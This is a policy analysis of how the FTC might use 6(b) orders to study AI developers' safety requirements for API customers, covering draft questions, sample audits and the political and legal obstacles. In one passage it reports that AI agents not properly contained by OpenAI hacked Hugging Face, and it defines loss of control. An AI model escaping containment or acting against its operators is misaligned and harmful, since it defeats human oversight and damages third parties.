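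## Whom would the FTC ask, and what would it have to ask?

Nine orders could cover the main American companies that sell access to AI models, but almost none of the businesses that build on those models. The FTC would need to write new questions about API customers, because the companion chatbot order barely covers them. It would also need to check some customer accounts itself or have the developers do so, because the number of customers a developer suspends is weak evidence of how many violators it missed.

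### Choosing nine companies

The Center for American Progress probably meant seven developers when it made its proposal in February 2024. One of them, Inflection, lost most of its staff to Microsoft a month later. The FTC can send nine orders without White House approval, so it has room for a few companies that the Center did not have in mind. A reasonable list might be:

| Recipients | What they could tell the FTC |
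|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | What they require of customers who buy access directly, and how they enforce it |
| Amazon Web Services and Microsoft | Who checks a deployer that reaches another company's model through their clouds |
| Meta | What a license can achieve once anyone can download the model |
| Snap and a small toy company | Whether the developer's requirements made any difference to the product |

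The cloud companies matter because a developer may not know all of its deployers. If a business uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic might assume that Amazon checks the customer while Amazon assumes that Anthropic does. The FTC could find such a gap only by asking both.

The companion order required each company to tell FTC staff within 14 days which questions it could not fully answer and who had the missing information. Under a similar rule, if Anthropic replied that only Amazon knew which Amazon cloud customers had lost access, staff could ask Amazon early in the study.

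The FTC would have to choose carefully which corporate entity receives each order. It told recipients of the companion order not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, though they had to provide any they already had. An order to Amazon's parent company with the same instruction could miss records that only Amazon Web Services keeps.

Two deployers can't represent the many thousands that use these models. Their answers would mainly help the FTC check what the developers said. If OpenAI told the FTC that it required an age check and the toy company had never heard of that requirement, staff would know to ask more questions. The FTC might also be able to send a different set of questions to another nine deployers, since the limit applies to identical questions. The White House could object if the two sets of questions overlapped much, and seeking its approval for a larger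 survey would be safer but slower.

The FTC would need to ask Meta different questions about its downloadable models. It could ask what Meta tested before releasing a model, what the license prohibits, and what Meta did when it learned of a violation. Meta can't count violations on computers it can't access, so the FTC shouldn't compare Meta's enforcement numbers with OpenAI's. But if the FTC left out downloadable models and studied only APIs, it would count the suspension of a deployer's API access as a success even if the deployer then switched to a downloadable model.

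### Nonprofits and foreign companies

Section 6(b), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, doesn't specify whether the "corporations" that must report include nonprofits. Elsewhere, the FTC Act defines a corporation as an organization that does business for its own profit or that of its members. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the FTC sue a nonprofit association because it brought economic benefits to its members, who were dentists in private practice. A research nonprofit that gives its models away, such as the Allen Institute for AI, would have a better argument that the FTC can't order it to report.

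The limit on the FTC's authority over nonprofits wouldn't affect the main developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell API access through for-profit companies. It could protect nonprofit hospitals and schools that use their APIs from 6(b) orders, although the FTC could still ask the developers about them.

It also matters for outside organizations that test models. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (October 2026) noted reports that the FTC was investigating METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those reports don't settle whether a 6(b) study could cover a nonprofit like METR, because the law on civil investigative demands defines "person" to include any legal entity.

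The difficulty with foreign developers is mostly enforcement. In 2020, the FTC ordered ByteDance to answer questions about TikTok, which had a large American business to protect. But a Chinese developer with no office or assets in the United States could ignore an order and the daily penalty. The FTC could get part of the information from American cloud companies instead. Amazon and Microsoft began offering a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, and they could report what they required of customers who used it.

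### Is AI safety the FTC's business?

In its April 2026 testimony, the FTC listed fraud, children's safety online, and privacy and data security among its priorities. Its AI cases have mostly been about deception. For example, it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as nearly 99 percent accurate when the tool was no more accurate than a coin flip.

The FTC has asked about safety requirements for API customers before, in an investigation. In a 2023 civil investigative demand, it asked OpenAI how it restricted other companies' use of the API and what technical or organizational controls those companies had to adopt, according to JD Supra's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* shows that some of these questions were about protecting personal information. The questions would be a good starting point for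 a study, though they went to only one developer.

Weapons and loss of control are harder to fit into the FTC's work. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't reliably stop it.

The best argument for including them is that the FTC doesn't have to suspect unfairness or deception before it sends a 6(b) order. Even under Section 5, according to LawAI, the FTC can act on harm that is likely but hasn't happened, and against a developer whose product criminals foreseeably misuse. A developer's safety claims can also be deceptive however dangerous its product is. If a developer falsely told the public that it verified everyone who used its most capable biology model, the FTC could treat that as a deceptive claim about a product.

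The best argument against this is that these risks have little to do with consumer protection. Someone who falls ill from an engineered virus may never have used an AI product, and the FTC has little experience in judging whether a model could help make one. LawAI cites commentators who called the ban on unfair practices an "awkward tool" for such risks. In a letter the Senate Commerce Committee published in 2023, Senator Ted Cruz complained that the FTC intended to police AI aggressively without explicit authorization from Congress. Ferguson seemed to share some of this concern in April 2026, when he told senators that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator," according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*.

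By October the FTC was interpreting its role more broadly. Zweifel-Keegan traces the change to the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI had not properly contained hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The FTC's investigation reportedly covers incidents of this kind. Curi reported that the FTC demanded marketing materials and records of security incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help it compare what the companies promised with what they did. But the FTC had not brought a case based on this broader interpretation, so no court had decided whether Section 5 supports it.

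Filters raise a separate problem because they affect what a chatbot says. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a developer would probably be deceiving consumers if it steered a model's answers toward goals they didn't expect without telling them. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argued that steering a model's answers is an editorial choice protected by the First Amendment. It compared the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict advertising of sugary foods on children's television, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

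The First Amendment objection to asking whether a developer requires a filter is much weaker than the objection to a rule about what the filter must block. However, developers might be reluctant to describe their filters in detail to an agency that could accuse them of deception.

The FTC could avoid most of these difficulties by asking about procedures and leaving technical judgments, such as how much virology a model should be allowed to explain, to other agencies. Checking a customer's identity, keeping logs and suspending accounts can help prevent both fraud and weapons development, and the FTC is well able to find out whether a developer does these things.

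### Draft questions for developers

The outline below is an illustration, not an FTC document. It borrows from the companion order but asks about businesses that use the API.

| Subject | What the order would ask |
|---|---|
| Written conditions | Provide each version of your safety requirements for API customers since January 2024. Which were conditions of access, and which were recommendations? |
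| Negotiated exceptions | How many customers have different terms on banned uses, filters, monitoring or data retention? Provide the agreements for your 50 largest customers and 50 others that FTC staff choose at random. Who approved each exception, and why? |
| Checks before access | What do you verify before a customer can use the API, and before it can use a restricted model? How many applicants did you reject, and for what reasons? |
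| Monitoring | What share of requests do your systems check, and what share do people review? Which customers are exempt? How many customers' products did you test yourself? |
| Complaints | How can a deployer's users report harm to you? How many reports did you receive each month, directly or through deployers, and what did you do about them? |
| Suspensions | How many customers did you warn, restrict, suspend and reinstate each month? Which rule did each one break, and how did you find out? |
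| Staffing | How many employees and contractors check API customers' compliance, and what are their jobs? |
| Cloud sales | Who is responsible for each of these tasks when a customer uses your model through another company? |

The definitions would matter as much as the questions. The companion order's definition of a "user" leaves out business customers, so the new order would need a separate term for them. It would also need to define an active account, because otherwise one developer might count every account that had ever made a request while another counted only those that had paid a bill that month.

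Randomly chosen agreements would show whether large customers get looser terms. Fifty ordinary agreements would provide the kind of comparison the partnerships study lacked, but they would be too few to reliably find a rare exception.

The most useful question may be how a developer discovered each violation. Two developers could suspend the same number of violators even though one found 90 percent of them through its own monitoring and the other learned of them from journalists.

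In the companion order, the FTC asked how many employees worked on trust and safety, testing and similar subjects. The new order should count the employees who check API customers separately from those who work on the developer's own products, because a company could have hundreds of safety employees and assign only three to its API customers.

The FTC could build on information it has already collected. The companion order let a company refer to its earlier answers if it had already given the FTC the same information in a study or an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to reuse some of their answers to the October demands. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that in late October the FTC was still planning to send demands to more organizations, so other recipients might have answers to reuse too.

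### Why suspension counts aren't enough

Even honest answers could give the wrong impression. Suppose the FTC studies two developers. Both developers and all their numbers are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Active API accounts | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Accounts suspended in a year | 400 | 150 |
| Suspensions per 1,000 active accounts | 2 | 7.5 |
| Violators in a random check of 500 active accounts | 25 (5%) | 5 (1%) |
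| Estimated violators still active | 10,000 | 200 |
| Estimated share of violators caught | 4% | 43% |

Developer A suspended more accounts, but Developer B suspended a larger share of its customers. Neither number measures how many violators each developer missed. B's suspension rate might be higher because it enforces its rules better or because a larger share of its customers break them.

The random check helps tell these explanations apart. Five percent of the accounts checked at A were breaking the rules, which implies about 10,000 violators among its 200,000 active accounts. A had suspended 400 others, so it caught 400 of about 10,400 violators, or roughly 4 percent. B caught 150 of about 350, or 43 percent.

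A third invented developer shows how misleading the suspension rate can be. It has 20,000 accounts and suspended all 20 that ever broke the rules, yet its rate of one per thousand is the lowest of the three.

These estimates have a margin of error because the check covers only 500 accounts at each developer. With 95 percent confidence, A has between about 6,500 and 14,600 active violators, and B has between about 65 and 460. So A caught between 3 and 6 percent of its violators, and B caught between 24 and 70 percent. The FTC could be confident that B did better, but it couldn't tell whether B caught a quarter of its violators or more than half. Checking 2,000 accounts at each developer would roughly halve the margin of error.

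The calculation also assumes that every suspended account had broken the rules, that none were active again at the time of the check, and that reviewers applied the same rules to both developers without making mistakes. Mistakes matter especially for B, because if reviewers wrongly flagged just 1 percent of innocent accounts, they would find about five "violators" there even if there were none. A second reviewer should therefore examine every flagged account.

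The two numbers also cover different periods, since the check finds accounts that are breaking the rules now and the suspensions took place over a year. A customer that ran a scam in March and closed its account in May would not appear in either number, so both developers probably caught a smaller share than the table suggests.

Finally, the calculation counts all accounts equally, though one violator might be a student with three users and another a companion app with three million. The FTC could check a larger share of the big accounts and then adjust the totals to account for the oversampling.

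A study therefore needs a sample audit as well as the developers' own counts.

### Could the FTC compel a sample audit?

Section 6(b) doesn't mention audits, but the FTC could argue that a developer files a special report when it reviews 500 accounts and reports the results. In the companion order, it asked for a "representative sample" of what chatbots told users on certain subjects. It could also cite the line-of-business orders that the D.C. Circuit upheld in 1978.

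A developer could reply that the FTC was asking it to conduct a new investigation of its customers. The companion order covered only information in a company's "possession, custody, or control," and a company that couldn't answer fully could give what it had and explain what was missing. The FTC probably has the better argument when the developer already has the logs, because reading them takes work but doesn't require collecting anything new. Its argument for making a developer keep conversations it normally deletes would be much weaker.

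Privacy law could also prevent the developer from handing over the conversations. At the end of the companion order, the FTC warned companies about the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts when providers of certain communications and computing services can disclose customers' messages and records. The safest approach would be for the developer's own staff to review the accounts and give the FTC only the results.

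The developer would then be assessing its own work, and it would have an obvious reason to find few violations. The FTC could make cheating harder by choosing the accounts at random from a numbered list and requiring a company official to swear to the results. FTC staff could also test some of the deployers' public products themselves, as the consumer group did with the talking teddy bear. That would be particularly useful for customers with zero data retention, because the developer might have no conversations to review.

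An independent auditor would be better still, but the FTC has usually obtained outside audits through settlements, as it did in most of its data security cases, according to LawAI. A company that receives a 6(b) order hasn't agreed to an audit.

Ferguson might be receptive to checking records. In September 2026 he said that "audit trails tell the real story," as Zweifel-Keegan reported, though he was talking about AI agents rather than API customers. If the FTC tries to compel a sample audit, it should make the audit a separate question in the order, so that a judge could strike that question and still enforce the rest, as in the St. Regis case.

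## What are the arguments for and against such a study?

A study would probably tell the public something new about how developers enforce their safety requirements. Even critics of past 6(b) studies have praised the facts that the FTC uncovered, and they object more to the advice it added. Large developers could bear the cost. The hardest objection to answer is that politics could influence the study, because the President can now fire FTC commissioners at will and the FTC has begun to take positions on what AI models should say.

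Most of these arguments come from disputes over other FTC studies and demands, especially the 2020 social media study. The arguments do not all apply equally well to AI developers.

### Would the FTC learn anything new?

When the FTC ordered the social media study, two Democratic commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, defended it in a joint statement with a Republican, Christine Wilson. The Washington Times (2020) quoted them as saying that policymakers and the public were "in the dark" about how the companies captured and sold users' data and attention. The Disruptive Competition Project similarly argues that 6(b) studies in general could be "invaluable" for policy research because the FTC can get information that isn't public.

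Holyoak opposed some of the recommendations in the social media report, but she said in *Oral Remarks of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that the report contained "valuable information," including descriptions of how the companies treated children and teenagers.

One hypothetical objection, which a developer would surely raise, is that anyone can read OpenAI's usage policies without an FTC order, and OpenAI will probably have rewritten them before the FTC publishes anything. Both OpenAI and Anthropic changed important rules in 2026. A study that began in February 2024 would have started with an Anthropic policy barely a page long, and a report on that page would now be mainly of historical interest.

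This is a good objection to a study that only collects policies, but it is much weaker against one that asks how many customers a developer checked, what it found and which customers got exceptions, because none of that is public. Enforcement records also stay useful for longer than policies do. If a developer promised periodic audits in 2025 and had carried out none by the end of 2026, the public would want to know that even if the developer had since reworded the promise.

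Old records could be an advantage. OpenAI stopped approving businesses in advance in 2022. The FTC could use records from before and after that change to see what kinds of products the company used to reject and whether it later caught similar ones. The comparison would be rough, but nobody outside the company can currently make it.

Delay is still a problem if the FTC wants current information. Past studies have taken from under six months to nearly four years, and the fastest drew complaints that the evidence was thin.

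Critics of the 2020 study also doubted that the FTC could compare the companies' answers. IAB, a trade group for online advertising, complained that the FTC had left out companies with similar businesses, such as Apple. The orders' definition of the services under study, which Holyoak quoted in her written statement, covered both private messaging and video streaming. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called the orders a "fishing expedition" and accused the FTC of seeking publicity.

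These criticisms would have less force against a study of API customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell much the same service, so the FTC could put the same questions to all four and get comparable answers. Even Phillips (2020), who voted against the 2020 orders, was not opposed to studying the industry. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, he wrote that he would "gladly join" his colleagues if the orders had really been about privacy practices, but called them an "undisciplined foray" into many other topics. His objection is a reason to keep the questions narrow, but FTC staff would be tempted to widen them. Even the companion chatbot order, which was mainly about safety, included questions about revenue.

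### Is guidance a way of making rules without rulemaking?

The Center for American Progress wanted guidance as well as facts, and there is a good case for guidance because Section 5 is so general. A developer can't tell from the word "unfair" whether it must make sure a toy company's content filter is on. The FTC could give better-informed advice about what is reasonable if it first learned what developers already do and what it costs them.

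Holyoak argued against such advice in her response to the social media report. According to the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2024), she wrote that the recommendations tried to "regulate private conduct through a sub-regulatory guidance document" and that some of them misstated current law. The law firm Venable wrote in *Amid Pushback, the FTC Issues Anticipated Report on Data Practices* (2024) that many of the recommendations went beyond what existing law required.

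The FTC described the report as a way to inform companies and policymakers, but Holyoak thought it was "unambiguously directing the private sector," as quoted in The Federalist's *FTC Commissioner Warns New Report Could Be Used By Big Tech* (2024). She was concerned about lawful speech because social media companies often respond to federal officials' statements by changing how they treat users' posts.

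A staff report has no formal legal force. A rule does, but to make one about unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC has to publish a proposal, take comments, offer an informal hearing and have reason to believe that the practice is widespread. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. A company that knowingly breaks such a rule can owe civil penalties, while a first violation of Section 5 usually carries none.

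In practice, companies respond to FTC statements much weaker than a rule. After the social media report, lawyers at Sheppard Mullin told clients in *FTC Social Media Staff Report Suggests Enforcement Direction and Expectations*, published in the National Law Review, that the report's recommendations signaled what the FTC was "beginning to expect" of companies that use large amounts of personal data. If a developer had just told the FTC under oath that it didn't require a filter, and a staff report then recommended one, the developer would probably start requiring it without waiting for a rule.

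Holyoak's criticism is therefore strong against the part of the proposal that would have the FTC decide what developers "should require," but it barely applies to the survey. The FTC could also answer some of the criticism by separating its findings from its advice, saying which recommendations reflect existing law, and inviting comments on a draft.

The study could lead to rulemaking instead of replacing it. The answers to 6(b) orders might show that a practice is widespread, which the FTC needs to establish before it proposes a rule. The Center for American Progress did not make this argument.

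### How close is the Facebook case?

The Center for American Progress cited the $5 billion penalty that Facebook agreed to pay in 2019 as a precedent for FTC action. The facts are quite close. A few hundred thousand people used a personality quiz app on Facebook that also collected data about tens of millions of their friends, and much of that data ended up with Cambridge Analytica. In its complaint, the government alleged that Facebook generally let outside apps in without screening them, once their makers had agreed to its terms. It also alleged that Facebook enforced those terms inconsistently and was sometimes influenced by how much money an app's maker brought in.

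The Center suspected that AI developers, much as Facebook had, accepted customers' promises to follow the rules and then did not check. As part of the remedy, Facebook had to cut off app makers that did not certify that they were following its policies. A similar requirement would suit AI developers, which could have each deployer certify every year that it had an age check or a working filter.

The legal basis is much less similar. Facebook settled an earlier privacy case with the FTC in 2012 under an order that prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required it to maintain a privacy program. The $5 billion was a penalty for violating that order. The FTC could not have demanded it for a first violation of Section 5, and a 6(b) study does not put any developer under an order.

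Such an order also gives the FTC power over a company for years. In January 2025 the FTC was still arguing with Facebook's parent company, Meta, about changes to its privacy order, and rejected several of Meta's objections. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson agreed with the decision but not with all of its reasoning (*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

The companies also differ in whom they made promises to. Facebook told its own users that they could control who saw their information, then gave it to others. But a My AI user may never have read anything OpenAI published. The FTC could still bring a deception case if OpenAI misled the public about how it polices its customers, but otherwise it would probably have to meet the unfairness test.

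Finally, the Facebook case ended in a settlement, and no court decided that Section 5 requires a platform to police the businesses that build on it. The case shows that the FTC has taken this problem seriously before and knows what a remedy might look like, but not that developers already have the duty the Center wanted the FTC to spell out.

### What would the study cost, and who would pay?

Companies often complain about the cost of answering the FTC. *A Respondent's Wishlist* (2025), by the law firm Kelley Drye, criticized requests for "all documents and communications" with no limit on the period they covered. It said that answering an FTC investigation shouldn't cost a business millions of dollars, and that the expense takes resources away from complying with the law. Its complaint was about investigations, not 6(b) studies, but a long 6(b) order can be just as demanding.

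OpenAI or Google could easily afford to comply with an order. Money may matter less to them than the time of the employees who check API customers, because they would have to explain the records. Complying would be harder for a small toy company, and the FTC could reasonably send it a much shorter order. The FTC also has limited staff, a problem Phillips raised in 2020, and it is more pressing when the agency is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

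Companies also worry that competitors will learn their secrets. Section 6(f) protects those secrets, but in a small study it can leave the FTC with few totals it can publish. In the line-of-business program of the 1970s, the FTC planned to publish a figure only if at least four companies had contributed to it. In a study like the one outlined earlier, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would answer as direct sellers, so under a similar rule, one missing answer would prevent the FTC from publishing a total for that group.

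#### Could the report help people misuse AI?

Another possible objection, specific to safety, is that the report could help criminals. If the FTC reported that one developer reviews almost no requests from customers with zero data retention, or that another takes ten days to act on a warning, someone planning fraud would know which service to choose. More precise descriptions of such weaknesses would make the report more useful to both deployers and criminals.

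The FTC can avoid most of this risk by leaving out thresholds, response times and company names. Developers could usually claim that these details are confidential anyway. Some details would add little risk because they are already public, such as the time OpenAI usually allows between a warning and a cutoff. The FTC could also send a developer its findings privately and give it time to fix a serious gap before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

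#### Would stricter requirements favor large companies?

The Center for American Progress acknowledged a version of this problem when it contrasted Facebook's loose supervision of outside apps with Apple's App Store, where Apple approves each app in advance. Apple's approach gives it much more control over safety, but the Center noted that it has also raised "tremendous competition concerns," since Apple may compete with the apps it reviews.

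AI developers are in a similar position. OpenAI sells its own chatbot to the same public that its API customers serve, and a strict approval process would let it delay a rival. Even a neutral requirement can hurt small companies, since a bank can hire people to review its chatbot's answers more easily than a start-up can.

These are good reasons to be careful about requirements, but they don't count much against a study. An order to OpenAI would not require anything of a start-up that uses its API. If the FTC asked about negotiated exceptions, it might find that large customers are exempt from rules that small ones have to follow. That would be valuable to the FTC because it is also responsible for protecting competition.

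### The President can now remove the commissioners

From 1914, the FTC Act let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner. The Court reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and did not exercise the President's power. As part of that argument, it said the FTC acted as an aid to the legislature when it studied a subject and reported on it for Congress.

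President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the failings listed in the statute. Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices sided with the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that because these are all executive powers, the President must be able to remove the people who exercise them.

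Roberts called investigative powers, along with the power to prosecute, "quintessentially executive." But elsewhere in the opinion he left open whether every government office has executive power, and cited an earlier case that described powers of "an investigative and informative nature" as perhaps only helping Congress to legislate. The two passages are difficult to reconcile, and Justice Thomas did not join the second.

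The second passage can't protect the commissioners, because the FTC does much more than investigate and inform. At most, it suggests that Congress could create a separate body to study industries, with members whom the President couldn't fire at will. Even then, a court might decide that forcing private companies to answer questions is an executive power. The old argument that the FTC's studies are work done for Congress was already weak, since the FTC starts most of them itself.

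The decision left the FTC's Section 6(b) power unchanged, but the President can now fire a commissioner for voting to send orders or for refusing to. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, warned that without protection from removal, agencies could become "mere political instruments" for punishing enemies and rewarding allies. She noted that the FTC had only two commissioners left.

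Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but thought Congress might never have given such agencies so much power if it had known that the President would control them. He urged the Court to return their lawmaking powers to Congress, and gave the FTC's power to define unfair and deceptive practices as an example. If other justices follow him, the FTC could have more trouble telling developers what Section 5 requires, but it could still ask them questions.

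### The Media Matters case

The FTC's demand to Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media, is the clearest example of how the agency can use its questions as a political weapon. In November 2023, Media Matters reported that ads for major brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X, and several companies paused their advertising. In May 2025, the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand while investigating whether groups had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts.

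The demand was very broad. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the FTC sought the organization's budgets, all its studies of social media advertising, the data and code needed to replicate them, and its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

Media Matters sued, claiming the FTC was punishing it for its reporting. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* makes the same argument, citing public statements by Ferguson and others about progressives who wanted to silence conservatives. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the demand and called the case a "straightforward First Amendment violation," according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

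An appeals court refused in October to lift the block while it considered the FTC's appeal. The two judges in the majority noted that the FTC had not told Media Matters which law it might have broken, but said the agency could still show that it would have sent the demand for a legitimate reason. The third judge, Justin Walker, a Trump appointee, dissented, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*.

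The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters dropped its lawsuit on May 4. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC confirmed that the group was not the target of any investigation and promised never to send it a substantially similar demand. The appeals court therefore never made a final ruling on whether the FTC had retaliated. But the FTC made large concessions to end the case, which suggests that it expected to lose.

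Winning such a dispute can still take a lot of work. The FTC also sent a demand to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that NewsGuard said it had handed over more than 41,000 pages before the FTC withdrew that demand too.

#### Would a 6(b) study be safer?

These were demands in an investigation, not 6(b) orders, and in one respect a 6(b) order is easier to abuse. The appeals judges were suspicious partly because the FTC hadn't identified a possible violation. The FTC doesn't have to identify one in a 6(b) study, so a judge would have one less clue that a demand was retaliation.

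On the other hand, singling out an enemy is harder when the FTC asks nine companies the same questions. The FTC usually publishes a sample order, so outsiders can check whether the questions match the stated purpose. The choice of companies would be the first thing to check. If the FTC sent orders to Anthropic and OpenAI but not to xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, was a senior adviser to Trump in 2025, the agency would need a convincing explanation.

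Companies also have a better chance of getting into court early than they once did. The conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation argues that *Axon v. FTC*, a unanimous 2023 Supreme Court decision, lets the target of an FTC demand bring a constitutional challenge without waiting for the agency to enforce the demand. The foundation also cites a 2026 case in which the Court unanimously recognized that a subpoena can itself harm First Amendment rights. A developer would still need evidence that the FTC was punishing it for something it had said.

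### What the FTC wants AI models to say

A developer might have a more specific reason to distrust the FTC. In December 2025, Trump ordered the agency to explain how its law applies when states require AI companies to alter truthful answers. The FTC responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposed policy statement that the commissioners approved 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

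The statement's theory is that steering a model's answers without telling users can be deceptive, based on the companies' own advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that AI companies have marketed their models as giving the best and most reliable answers they can. The FTC singled out a Colorado AI law, which it said appeared to force companies to change their models' answers to serve the state's "ideological objectives."

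The FTC's earlier AI cases had mostly been about exaggerated claims for what a product could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Testing whether a detector recognizes AI-written text is fairly easy, but deciding whether a model's answer about race or religion is accurate can be much harder. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth."

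The law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance, but it still advised clients to review their AI tools carefully. The comment period closed on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as processing the comments.

A study of safety requirements would ask developers which answers they block, and the FTC could use the same information to look for steering. However, safety rules and secret steering may overlap less than they seem to. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. Developers already publish rules against helping people make weapons, so it would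 be hard to call a refusal to give bomb-making instructions secret steering.

Filters for hate speech or medical misinformation are a harder case. People disagree about what belongs in those categories, and a deployer's users may never have seen the developer's policy. If a study led developers to expect the FTC to treat such filters as deception, they might stop requiring them, which would weaken the safety requirements the study was meant to strengthen.

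#### The Rytr reversal

The FTC's decision to set aside its order against the writing service Rytr may be less political than it looks. The decision came in December 2025, after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for a review of past FTC orders that might burden AI innovation. A skeptic could say that the FTC was giving the White House the lighter approach it had asked for.

But the reversal was consistent with what Ferguson and Holyoak already believed. Both had voted against the Rytr complaint in 2024, when a Democrat was President, objecting that the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do with a general-purpose tool. The agency gave a similar reason when it canceled the order.

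The FTC abandoned its view of a supplier's responsibility about a year after making the order final. If it advised AI developers to police their deployers, a later Commission could withdraw that advice just as quickly, perhaps after companies had spent money following it. A change of leadership would have much less effect on the facts in a published study.

### The case for a politically controlled FTC

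Roberts argued that presidential control makes agencies more accountable because, when an agency uses its power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* makes the same point from the perspective of regulated parties, arguing that commissioners protected from removal could set policy and bring cases affecting millions of people with "no meaningful check on their power."

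The old FTC was political too. Gorsuch recounted that Humphrey got his seat largely through loyalty to the Republican party and had close connections with lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Humphrey had called the agency a "publicity bureau" for socialist propaganda. A President's involvement also doesn't necessarily spoil a study. In 1917 Wilson requested the meatpacking inquiry, which preceded an important law.

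This argument works best for decisions that voters notice. If the President ordered the FTC to stop investigating a dangerous product, opponents could make it an election issue. Very few people would base their vote on whether the FTC had asked Anthropic about its API contracts, and fewer would notice if it had dropped a question that would have embarrassed a friendly company. Sotomayor also pointed out that Presidents already had a lot of influence over the FTC. They choose its chair and help shape its budget, and its priorities have changed from one administration to the next.

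A study might also lack scrutiny from a dissenting commissioner. Phillips, Holyoak and Ferguson all published criticisms of 6(b) studies while the FTC was conducting them, and readers could use those criticisms to judge the work. The FTC Act still allows no more than three commissioners from one party, but it doesn't require the President to fill the other seats. If two commissioners from the same party approved a study, there might be no critic inside the agency who was free to publish an objection.

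Congress could try to restore some of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners for a vote, or a majority large enough to need support from the minority party. It warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. If 6(b) orders had required a minority-party vote in the summer of 2026, the FTC could not have sent any until the President appointed a commissioner from outside his party.

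## Would another route find out more, or sooner?

In the fall of 2026, the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for possible violations of the law, not studying their customer terms. The agency will probably learn more about safety incidents at those two companies from the investigation than it could from a 6(b) study. But the companies' answers may never become public, and the investigation doesn't seem to focus on API customers. Laws in California and the European Union already require developers to disclose some of their general conditions, but not how they enforce them or which customers get exceptions. A congressional committee could probably get this information soonest if it chose to request it.

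### From a news leak to a demand for testimony

The New York Post reported the investigation on September 30, 2026, and the FTC confirmed it the same day. The agency is looking at whether the companies broke the FTC Act, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). The confirmation was unusual because the FTC ordinarily keeps investigations private, and staff need the Commission's permission to reveal one that the company hasn't already made public.

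Officials gave different accounts of when the investigation began. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates it to the summer. A senior FTC official told the Post that it started "a few weeks ago," but also that it predated the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed in July. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports more cautiously that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the hack made them more urgent. The timing matters because an investigation that began before the hack might cover more than escaped AI agents.

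On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to OpenAI and Anthropic. An unnamed source told Curi that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC confirmed to CBS News that it had sent the demands but declined to comment further.

Anthropic described the demand it received in the public filing for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) gives the subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Those categories are broad enough to include API customers, but neither account mentions them.

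On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies.

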